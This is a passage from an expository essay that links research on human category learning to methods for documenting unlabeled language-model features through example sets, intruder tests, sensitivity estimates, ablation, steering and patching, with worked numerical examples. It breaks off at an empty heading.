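Ashby, Maddox and colleagues studied what they call information-integration categories, in which people must combine two dimensions that have no common unit. *A neurocomputational theory of how explicit learning bootstraps early procedural learning* gives a typical pair. The items could be striped disks, where x is the spacing of the stripes and y is their tilt. In category A, x averages 40 and y averages 60, and in category B these averages are reversed. Within each category, x and y vary widely but rise and fall together. The best rule that uses only one number is right 78.5 percent of the time. Checking which number is larger would be right more than 99 percent of the time, but "the tilt is greater than the spacing" means nothing to someone looking at a disk.

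People can still learn to sort such items well above chance. According to an influential theory called COVIS (short for "competition between verbal and implicit systems"), they do this with an implicit system, which links what a person sees to the response they make and strengthens the link when feedback shows that the response was right. The feedback has to come quickly, before the brain's record of the item and response fades. A separate, explicit system tests rules that people can put into words and holds them in working memory.

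This theory predicts that people will learn information-integration categories poorly from passive viewing. Ashby, Maddox and Bohil (2002) compared people who guessed each item's category and then received feedback with people who were shown each item along with its category. The two groups did about equally well when a one-dimensional rule separated the categories, but feedback worked better for information-integration categories. *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* states that information-integration learning appears impossible without feedback on each trial. In another experiment, Ashby and colleagues switched the response keys partway through training. *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?* reports that the switch affected information-integration learning but not rule learning, which suggests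 that the information-integration learners had learned links to particular responses.

Critics reply that a rule with one relevant dimension is easier to learn. Edmunds, Milton and Wills (2015) found that feedback could also be better than observation for learning rules, so feedback's advantage is not by itself evidence of a second learning system.

The same dispute arose over late feedback. Smith and colleagues had people sort rectangles of dots that varied in size and density, and either gave feedback after every trial or held it until six trials were done. Delaying feedback hurt information-integration learning but not the learning of a one-dimensional rule. Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky then used lines that varied in length and angle, and added a two-dimensional rule that put short, upright lines in category A and all other lines in category B. Late feedback hurt the learning of this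 rule as much as it hurt information-integration learning.

Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) replicated both results in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* and then tried the two-dimensional rule with the dots. The table gives average accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials.

| Items | Category | Immediate feedback | Late feedback |
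|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | One-dimensional rule | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Information-integration | 82% | 71% |
| Dots, second experiment | Two-dimensional rule | 76% | 72% |
| Dots, second experiment | Information-integration | 84% | 70% |
| Dots, repeat of the second | Two-dimensional rule | 75% | 72% |
| Dots, repeat of the second | Information-integration | 82% | 70% |
| Lines | Two-dimensional rule | 82% | 74% |

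With the dots, late feedback did little measurable harm to learning the two-dimensional rule, contrary to the critics' explanation. But COVIS does not explain why lines and dots would differ. People may have fallen back on a one-dimensional rule when they saw the dots, but then they should have done the same in the information-integration task. The averages leave out people who hadn't learned, including 11 of the 20 who received late feedback on information-integration categories in the second experiment. Leaving them out probably makes the harm from late feedback look smaller than it was.

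The evidence does not settle whether people have a separate implicit system. A training course can use immediate feedback either way, because late feedback never produced higher accuracy in these experiments and often produced much lower accuracy. Feedback that explains the answer may be better still. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* notes that people typically learn concepts better from explanations than from being told only whether they were right or what the correct answer was. However, a teacher who cannot state what defines the category cannot give such an explanation.

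### Choosing and ordering the examples

The order of examples can matter as much as feedback. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people six landscapes by each of 12 painters. The six pictures appeared in a row for half of the painters and were mixed with other artists' pictures for the rest. People were better at identifying who had painted a new picture when they had seen that artist's work mixed with others', although most believed that seeing one artist's pictures together had worked at least as well.

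Mixing spreads an artist's paintings out in time and also puts different artists side by side. Kang and Pashler (2012) tested these effects separately and found that the benefit came from the contrast between artists. Spacing out one artist's paintings without mixing in others gave no such benefit. Carvalho and Goldstone (2014) found that mixing helped when categories resembled each other, whereas grouping helped when the members of each category looked very different from one another. This is plausibly because mixing draws attention to differences between categories and grouping draws attention to what members share. In a meta-analysis, Brunmair and Richter (2019) found an average benefit from mixing of 0.42 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.67 for paintings, but for words mixing was worse than grouping by 0.39.

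What people infer from examples also depends on how they think someone chose them. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) described this with Bayesian inference, in which a learner weighs each possible category by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the examples. If the examples are random members of a category h that contains |h| items, the probability of drawing a particular sequence of n examples is

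P(examples | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ

Under the size principle, smaller categories that fit the examples gain support over larger ones, and they gain more with each example. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, drawn at random from an unknown category of whole numbers up to 100. There are 50 even numbers but only six powers of two from 2 upward, so the first example favors "powers of two" by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1. If the learner initially thought "even numbers" was 20 times as plausible, "even numbers" is still ahead after one example. After four examples, the evidence favors "powers of two" by about 4,800 to 1, because four random even numbers would very rarely all be powers of two. This easily overcomes the initial preference.

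The calculation fails if the examples aren't random members of the category. If someone picks numbers without regard to the category and then says which ones belong, every category consistent with the answers fits equally well, whatever its size. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012) found that most people generalize as if they assumed something between these two ways of choosing examples, with large differences from person to person. From the same examples, one person can therefore learn a narrow category and another a broad one, which is a problem for anyone using examples to describe a network feature.

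A helpful teacher does better than random choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths model a teacher who prefers examples that will lead the learner to the right category, and a learner who takes this into account:

P(teacher shows example | category) ∝ P(learner infers category | example)

P(learner infers category | example) ∝ P(teacher shows example | category) × P(category)

Suppose a word means either "dalmatian" or "dog", the two meanings are equally plausible, and the only dogs available are a dalmatian and a poodle. If the teacher picks at random from the dogs that fit the word and shows the dalmatian, the size principle gives "dalmatian" a probability of 2/3. But a helpful teacher who meant "dog" would consider how each example affects the learner. The poodle would make the learner certain that the word means "dog", while the dalmatian would leave the learner only 1/3 confident of that.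 If the teacher chooses each animal in proportion to that confidence, she shows the poodle three times in four. A learner who knows this and sees the dalmatian raises the probability of "dalmatian" to 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Repeating the reasoning raises it further.

In their test of the model, teachers marked points on a screen to convey a hidden rectangle. They tended to mark opposite corners, as the model predicts. Two such points are enough to identify the rectangle if the learner knows that a teacher chose them. A learner who thinks the points are a random sample would have to allow for the rectangle being larger.

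### Adding a nonsense label

A name may help people learn a category even if the name tells them nothing about the category. In *Language is not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) asked people to sort drawings of aliens into those to approach and those to avoid. Everyone received feedback on each choice, and some people then saw or heard a nonsense word for that kind of alien. The word added no information, since the feedback had already given the answer, but people who received it learned faster. In a second experiment, learning a nonverbal association with each kind did not help.

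This result is now in doubt. FORRT's replication record for *Language is not Just for Talking* lists one attempt, by Kaicher and colleagues (2026), who did not find that labels sped up learning. Other work suggests that any benefit depends on the category. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* presents a model in which a label leads people to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning if they are right and slows it down if they are wrong.

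People can also come to depend on a label. *To call a cloud 'cirrus'* reports an experiment with invented creatures in which people who had heard category labels during a first round of training were slower to respond in a second round without them. The experimenters had not predicted this. They suggest that people had been using the sound of the label to identify the category instead of looking closely at the creatures.

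A shared label may still make communication easier. *Mind Melds* found that when people learned labels for two categories, their mental representations of the items became more alike from person to person. The test was very small, with only two categories, and agreement between people doesn't show that they have learned the right category.

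## Building an example set for a feature

If people can learn a category they cannot name from well-chosen examples, a researcher can document an unlabeled feature in the same way. An example set is a collection of inputs that conveys a feature to a reader, and it includes some inputs that activate the feature and some that do not. Unlike an auditor's private sense of a feature, it can go into a report, and colleagues can test themselves on it. To build one for a language model, a researcher can:

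1. Run the model over several different bodies of text and record how strongly the feature fires on each token.
2. Sort the firings into bands by strength and draw passages at random from every band.
3. Add near misses, which closely resemble the activating passages but do not activate the feature.
4. Mark the tokens on which the feature fires.
5. Hold back some passages of both kinds, and test whether a reader who has studied the others can tell which of them activate the feature.

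The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, the earliest of them on networks that classify images.

### Early evidence from images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether pictures alone can convey what a unit in a vision network responds to. Participants saw images that activated the unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when the examples were photographs, which the team had included only as a baseline. They were right 82 percent of the time when the examples were synthetic images that a program had adjusted to activate the unit strongly.

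In a second experiment, participants were 73 percent accurate with a single strongly activating photograph and 91 percent accurate with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. Those who knew about such networks did no better than those who did not. When the researchers looked through the units afterwards, they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and could not explain them. Examples can apparently convey a pattern that even specialists struggle to put into words.

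Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to understand. None of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, the 6.8-million-parameter network from the earlier study. But the largest network had only 89 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about current models.

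### Where the activating passages come from

The choice of texts can change what a feature seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, an early language model, can appear to encode a single, simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. They attribute this illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. If a neuron responds to several kinds of sentence and a collection contains only one of them, a researcher who uses only that collection is likely to give the neuron a confident but wrong label.

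The same illusion arises for linear combinations of neurons' activations, so looking at directions instead of single neurons does not remove it. SAE features may be cleaner units than neurons, but using an SAE does not widen the range of texts the examples come from. An example set should therefore draw on several text collections and name them.

Sampling only the strongest firings creates a similar problem. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with passages from the 20 inputs that activate each one most strongly. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, nearly all the strongest firings are on references to the bridge, but the feature also fires more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Someone who had seen only the strongest firings would wrongly predict that the feature doesn't fire on other bridges.

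Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much this can matter, using example images only from the extremes of activation. When the test images also came from the extremes, people were right about 80 percent of the time. When the team repeated the task on two of the networks with test images from the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates a unit more than 99 percent of images do. The units that people found easiest at the extremes were not reliably the easiest in the harder test. The team did not try adding examples from lower bands, so the experiment shows the problem but not whether sampling every band solves it.

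How the researcher divides the bands also matters. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times at strengths of up to 10, with 900 firings below 2 and only five above 8. With five bands of equal width, the five strongest firings get as much room in the example set as the 900 weakest. With ten bands of 100 firings each (deciles), the top band stretches from 2 to 10 and mixes moderate firings with extreme ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects that Anthropic's feature browser uses evenly spaced intervals without stating what fraction of the firings each holds.

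That fraction is easy to print, and readers need it to judge what is typical. I expect deciles to be the better default for predicting when a feature fires, with the top decile split further because strong firings add more of the feature's direction to the activation.

### Near misses and marked tokens

Passages that do not activate a feature are useful only if a reader might have expected them to activate it. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for labeling features, notes that randomly sampled counterexamples are a weak test of precision, meaning how often a predicted activation is real. For the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a random inactive passage might be a recipe, which doesn't rule out any explanation a reader would have guessed. A corrected version of a line of code that activates the feature shows that the error matters, and an English sentence with a typo shows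 that the error has to be in code.

Near misses can come from passages that activate a closely related feature but not the one in question, or from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In the August 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, researchers had Claude write pairs of sentences that were as similar as possible except that only one involved a given concept, such as sarcasm or the placebo effect. They then gave Claude a feature's activating examples and asked which sentence of a pair had activated it. They designed this test because features often fired on only one of two prompts that seemed to fit equally well. For example, a "flower" feature might respond to one kind of flower and not another.

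In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made similar pairs of images, for example by changing a bird's belly from plain to striped. They found that enlarging an SAE's dictionary could make the features matched to an attribute respond less faithfully to changes in that attribute.

Both methods start from a concept that already has a name. For an unlabeled feature, the researcher can instead take an activating passage, change one word or phrase at a time, and run the model after each change. An edit that stops the feature from firing produces a near miss, even if nobody knows why it worked. Edits that make no difference are also worth including because they show which changes don't affect the feature.

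Marking the active tokens tells the reader where to look. A feature might respond to the topic of a passage, to one phrase or to a comma, and an unmarked passage leaves all of these open. A method that Paulo and Belrose call example embedding scoring suggests how much is lost when a reader cannot use the marks. They used a small model that turns a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For a new text q, the method compares

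(average cosine similarity of q to activating examples) − (average cosine similarity of q to non-activating examples)

This difference should be larger for new texts that activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose scored the method by how often an activating text ranked above a non-activating one, where chance is 0.5. The scores were close to 0.5 except in the top decile, where they ranged from 0.64 to 0.70. They suspect that the small model responded to the general context and made little use of the marked tokens. The method is fast, but a low score is poor evidence that people would fail to understand a feature.

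The reader also needs enough text before the marked token, because in these models only earlier text can affect a feature's strength there. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, cut excerpts with ten tokens on either side of the active one and kept a feature only if at least 90 percent of its excerpts still activated it. In SAEs with about a million features, 79 percent of the features they evaluated failed this check. A researcher should run the model again on every shortened excerpt and restore more context where the feature no longer activates.

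### Testing a reader with an intruder

A simple way to use the held-back passages is Paulo and Belrose's test, in which the reader picks the odd one out of five texts, each 32 tokens long. Four of the texts activate the feature and come from the same decile of activation strength. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one. The active tokens in the four texts are marked, and about as many random tokens are marked in the intruder, so the reader cannot identify it from the marks alone.

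The human judges averaged 65 percent accuracy, and 78 percent when the texts came from the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80 percent for a third of the features and below 30 percent for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was usually less accurate on the same test, but its scores for the features correlated with the human scores at 0.84. It is therefore practical to screen thousands of features with a language model and save people's time for the important ones.

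However, Paulo and Belrose judged the texts themselves, and they know far more about such features than most readers would. The model they studied, SmolLM2, has only 135 million parameters. They also saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per feature, so the score for any one feature is rough. With 15 sets and a true accuracy of 65 percent, chance alone would typically shift the score by about 12 percentage points. A researcher testing a single feature should allow for chance, since someone who guesses on ten sets gets five or more right about 3 percent of the time.

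The intruder is also easier to spot than a near miss, because it usually comes from an unrelated feature. A reader who noticed only that the other four texts were about medicine could pass without knowing which medical texts activate the feature. Passing would be better evidence that the reader understands the feature if the intruders were near misses. Anthropic's August update describes another demanding test, in which Claude sees examples of two features and decides which one a new passage activates. If the two features are closely related, this test shows whether the example sets distinguish them.

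Paulo and Belrose also used intruders to check whether a feature's meaning changes with its strength. All five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If strength made no difference to meaning, a reader could only guess and would be right about 20 percent of the time. When the intruder came from the lowest decile and the other four texts from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, found it 51 percent of the time. With one strong text among four weak ones, it did worse than chance, at about 13 percent. Strong activations therefore seem to share something that weak ones often lack. This is a good reason to print each passage's band beside it, so that readers do not look for one pattern across all of them.

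### Similar texts that the feature misses

A reader can pass all these tests and still be wrong about how reliably the feature fires. The July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates two quantities:

specificity = P(the concept is present | the feature fires)

sensitivity = P(the feature fires | the concept is present)

Suppose a collection of one million passages contains 200 polite refusals, and a feature fires on 100 of them and on nothing else. Its specificity is 100/100, or 1, and its sensitivity is 100/200, or 0.5, so an auditor who relied on it to detect polite refusals would miss half of them. The example set doesn't reveal this. Every activating example is a polite refusal, so the set looks coherent and readers pick out the intruder every time. Random counterexamples would not reveal the missed refusals either, because only about one in 10,000 of the non-activating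 passages is a polite refusal.

Anthropic's researchers measured sensitivity by having Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets, then counting how often the feature fired on the relevant ones. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, even this many snippets included too few relevant examples. The method also needs a named concept to search for, which an unlabeled feature does not have.

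Tian and colleagues found a way around this. They gave a language model 15 activating excerpts with the active tokens marked, ten of them among the strongest, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They did not provide a label, and in early trials adding an automatically written one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The estimate is then

sensitivity ≈ (generated texts on which the feature fires) / (generated texts)

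For the polite-refusal feature, five of ten new refusals might activate it, a rate of 0.5. With only ten texts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, so it is worth testing an important feature on a hundred or more.

The researcher should then compare the hits with the misses. For example, all five hits might contain an apology while none of the misses do. If the feature fires on nearly all of a fresh batch of refusals with apologies, the original examples did not make this condition clear, and refusals without apologies should be added to the set as near misses. If the hits and misses show no difference, the feature may cover an arbitrary part of the category, perhaps because another feature has absorbed the rest. The example set should then include the measured sensitivity, since no choice of examples would let a reader predict which cases the feature misses.

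Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored well, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. These figures don't cover rare features or those that needed longer context, which the team had already excluded and which together made up about four-fifths of their sample. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

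Low scores could mean that the language model wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators rated texts without knowing where they came from. They judged 79 percent of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate it. One of the three authors was an annotator, but the blinding makes bias less of a concern. Still, three of the eight well-labeled features that scored zero may have done so because the generated texts began with the target words, with no context before them.

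### What an auditor can verify from examples

A good example set lets an auditor verify a feature's typical triggers without trusting the researcher's interpretation. The auditor can run the model on the passages to confirm the activation strengths, draw a new random sample to check that the set is representative, and take the test on held-back passages for themselves.

Rare triggers are much harder to rule out. Suppose one in 1,000 of a feature's firings comes from a kind of passage unlike the others. A random sample of 50 firings will miss it 95 percent of the time, and the auditor would need about 3,000 firings for a 95 percent chance of including it. A trigger that never occurs in the collected texts, such as a secret phrase, will not appear in a sample of any size. Generated texts are unlikely to reveal such triggers, because they imitate the examples already found. EleutherAI makes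 a similar point about generating texts from a written label: for a feature that fires on "stop", a language model might keep writing "don't stop" and never "won't stop".

Some features may be too rare to have an example set. In Anthropic's July update, Chris Olah notes that an SAE with 13 million features included features for some San Francisco neighborhoods, while Claude also had information about small coffee shops in the city. Olah suggests that the vast majority of features may be too rare for current methods to find.

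An auditor also cannot learn a feature's effects from its examples. A feature that fires on polite refusals might make the model more likely to refuse, or it might only help the model track who has refused what. The example sets could be identical in both cases, so the auditor can distinguish them only by changing the feature and observing what the model does.

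## Describing a feature by what it causes

To find out whether the polite-refusal feature makes a model refuse or only helps it keep track of refusals, a researcher has to change the feature and see what happens to the output. The results can serve as a description even if the feature has no label. One entry might look like this:

On 200 prompts that ask which country a city is in, the feature fires at strengths of 3 to 5, compared with a maximum of 9 over ten million tokens of text. Removing it lowers the correct country's logit by a median of 1.2, and by between 0.1 and 2.4 on 90% of these prompts. On 200 other prompts where the feature fires, removing it changes no logit by more than 0.2.

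A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The entry covers the inputs, the strength, the change to the feature, the affected outputs and the size of the effect. Another researcher would need all five to repeat the test.

### Four measurements

Let x be an activation, d the feature's direction and f its strength in x. The cheapest measurement doesn't require running the model. The matrix W_U has one row per token, and the feature's direct effect on the logit of token t is

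direct effect = f × (W_U[t] · d)

if we ignore the final rescaling. This leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, which the Jacobian lens at least estimates on average.

Ablation includes the later layers. The researcher runs the model with and without the feature and compares the logits:

ablation effect = logits(x − f·d) − logits(x)

Comparing the original activation with an SAE reconstruction that lacks the feature would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points this out and uses the reconstruction in both runs. The formula above avoids the problem by leaving the error in place in both runs. A researcher can also set the feature's strength to its average, or to its value on an unrelated text, instead of to zero.

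Steering adds the feature:

x → x + α × m × d

In *Many Are My Names* (2026), m is the feature's peak strength across a collection of texts, so α = 1 adds the feature at that strength. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, instead multiply by the strength of the strongest feature on the prompt. A "steering factor of 10" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also gives the unit. It is best to test a range of values, including small and negative ones, and report the effect of each.

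Patching gives the feature the strength it has on another input. To patch from input A into input B:

x_B → x_B + (f_A − f_B) × d

If A and B differ in only one respect, such as which city they mention, the result shows whether the feature carries that difference to the output.

### An ablation in numbers

Suppose a prompt ends with "Paris is in the country of" and only three tokens have a real chance of coming next: "France" with a logit of 3, "Spain" with 1 and "Italy" with 0. The probability of "France" is

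e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.09 / 23.80 = 0.84

The feature fires at strength 4. The dot product of its direction with the row for "France" is 0.5, and with the other two rows it is 0, so its direct effect on "France" is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If nothing else in the model changed in response, ablating the feature would lower the logit of "France" to 1 and its probability to 0.42.

The researcher runs the model without the feature and gets a logit of 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62. Later parts of the model have made up for some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this self-repair and measure it as

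self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect) = −1.2 − (−2) = 0.8

On a prompt where "France" starts with a logit of 8, the same drop of 1.2 would lower its probability only from 99.9 to 99.6 percent. If a description gave only probabilities, the feature would look important on one prompt and useless on the other, so the description should give the logits too.

### Descriptions based on outputs

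A feature's measured effects sometimes reveal a name that the passages activating it did not. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and makes words about war more likely. Together, the two observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

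One study compared three sources of information for labeling a feature: the passages that activate it most strongly, the tokens on which it has the largest positive and negative direct effects, and the tokens whose logits change most when it is amplified on random prompts. A language model turned each source into a phrase describing the feature. To test a phrase against inputs, another model wrote five texts that should activate the feature according to the phrase and five that should not. To test it against outputs, a judge model read three sets of texts, one generated while the feature was amplified and two generated while other features were amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the phrase.

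Labels from passages usually did better on the input test and labels from tokens on the output test, often by wide margins. For Google's Gemma-2, combining the sources raised scores on both tests by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single source. For features in the model's main stream of activations, the best combinations still passed the output test only about two-thirds of the time, compared with one-third for guessing.

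Describing a feature by what it causes helps most when its triggers are hard to describe. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next, and describing those places would require reproducing much of the model's own reasoning.

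They score a description of a feature's effects by how much easier it is to guess from text the model wrote under the intervention:

score = average of [log p(description | text with the intervention) − log p(description | text without it)]

A strong enough intervention would force the same output every time, making its effect trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention. In the one layer they tested, SAE features scored higher than random ones, and many features that had scored poorly on inputs had effects that were easy to describe.

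Output-based labels rely on lists of tokens, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge may describe a feature poorly if words don't easily express what it does, for example if it tracks position in a text. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Early-layer features tended to match the words that activated them, late-layer features tended to match the words they promoted, and middle-layer features typically did neither. The effects of middle-layer features may be easier to describe through the later features they influence.

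### Steering beyond natural strengths

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) observes that researchers treat successful steering as a sign that they have interpreted a feature correctly. But they often steer at strengths the model never reaches by itself. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment used ten times the feature's normal maximum, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied features by up to 15.

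In one of Arad and colleagues' examples, a feature in Gemma-2 fires on the word "primary". At low and medium strengths, it had no clear effect on how the model continued "She saw a". At high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone who tried only the high setting might wrongly conclude that the feature promotes talk of schools.

It is a warning sign if the effect appears only above the feature's natural maximum, or if the text becomes less coherent as the effect grows. No single steering strength suits every feature. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the geometry of an SAE's directions partly predicts how much steering a feature needs, but on one of the models tested it predicted only whether a feature could be steered at all.

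It helps to use only strengths that occur naturally, as patching does by design, but a natural strength can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the activation. Grant and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center, outside the circle. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves more generally that, under realistic assumptions, the probability that a steered activation exactly equals one that some prompt produces is zero.

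I don't think that theorem should worry a careful experimenter much, because even a minuscule difference counts as a mismatch. Grant and colleagues argue that a departure from natural activations is harmless if later layers ignore it, and that the harm depends on the claim being made. An unnatural activation is an objection to the claim that a feature makes the model write about schools in ordinary use, but not to the claim that amplifying the feature to ten times its maximum does so.

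A feature's natural response to an input is a poor guide to what steering the feature will do. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two directly. Researchers edited a driving model's input images, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and recorded how each feature responded. They then amplified the features one at a time and measured the change in braking. The direction of the change matched the edit 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variance. The match may be weak partly because an edited image changes many features at once, so a feature can respond to a red light without itself causing the car to brake.

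### When other components compensate

Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed component, makes a feature look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it in language models during factual recall, and Rushing and Nanda then studied it on general text. They replaced the output of single attention heads (components that move information between tokens) with the head's output on unrelated text. For many heads in later layers, this changed the model's output less than the head's direct effect implied. Repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so that removing the head improved the prediction.

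Part of the compensation comes from the final rescaling, which divides the activation by a number proportional to its length. Removing a component usually shortens the activation, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this might explain 30 percent of self-repair, and they conclude that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They compare pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, and measure an intervention by how far it moves a component between its values on the two. If a is the component's value on the original statement, a′ its value on the opposite one, and v the value the researcher sets, the dose is

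λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 puts it halfway between those values. Suppose a component has a value of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of (0 − 8) / 4 = −2. This pushes the component well past its value on the false statement, even if the experimenter meant only to remove it.

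Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the model's answer at different doses. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly linearly between −1 and 1, and the slopes showed that 52 of these worked against the original component. These 52 were already opposing its signal before the damage, and their opposition weakened as the signal did, so they were not backups that switched on afterward.

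The straight lines also predicted results at doses that the researchers had not used to fit them. But the experiment covers only one true-or-false task, and the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words about truth, so the account may not extend to the messier repair that Rushing and Nanda saw. A researcher can look for compensation by comparing the direct effect with the ablation effect and by testing intermediate doses. If the question is what the model would do without the feature, the correct answer includes compensation.

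### Effects through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also produce the expected output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the output seems to depend only on the third.

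Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that points equally along the first two values, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch leaves the third value unchanged. This happens because the first value differs between the inputs, and the patch uses that difference to change the second value, which is normally dormant.

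They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The test sentences name two people, say that one of them gave something away, and stop just before the recipient's name. They used an optimizer to search one layer for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent on average, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. A direction they found elsewhere in the model, which they consider genuine, kept most of its effect under the same test.

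In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the third value in the copying network also fails the test, although Makelov and colleagues treat it as the genuine one. Removing the ignored part of its direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. Wu and colleagues also note that the patch in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer only 4.2 percent of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

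The first objection shows that the test isn't conclusive by itself. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the copying network, which direction counts as genuine depends on the choice of coordinates. The GPT-2 case is stronger because part of a layer had a large effect while the whole layer did not.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested ways to detect when an intervention works through a pathway that ordinary prompts don't activate. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and switched them off to see which interventions had relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Measuring how far an intervention moved the activation from natural ones was little help in identifying the interventions that used these pathways. It was more useful to hold later neurons within their natural ranges and check whether the effect disappeared.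 This test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

In unmodified models, their test flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions. This suggests that few of them worked by pushing neurons outside their ranges, but the test caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within range. Optimized directions did much worse. On a pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of their successes relied mainly on a planted pathway when it drove neurons out of range. SAE features should be less prone to this problem because SAE training doesn't search for directions that change the output. But a researcher who tries thousands of features and reports the one with the most striking effect is doing a similar search.

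### Effects that depend on context

The same ablation can have different effects on different prompts. Hoang and colleagues removed individual SAE features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 contexts each and tested whether the logits changed in a consistent direction. Among features involved in recalling a city's country, the direction was consistent for only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data.

Features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt were no more consistent, but they mattered to the model's performance. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words and output the label that the prompt had paired with them. Removing nine of these features together lowered accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine similarly active features lowered it to about 94 percent on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that such features support an operation whose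 output depends on the prompt, so a feature that helps copy a word would promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another.

Averaging over prompts would hide this, because the effects on individual words largely cancel. The description could instead record the effect on the correct token in each prompt. If that effect also varies widely, the researcher should report the spread and group prompts with similar effects. These results come from one layer of a small model, so the proportions may differ in other layers or models.

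### What an auditor can verify

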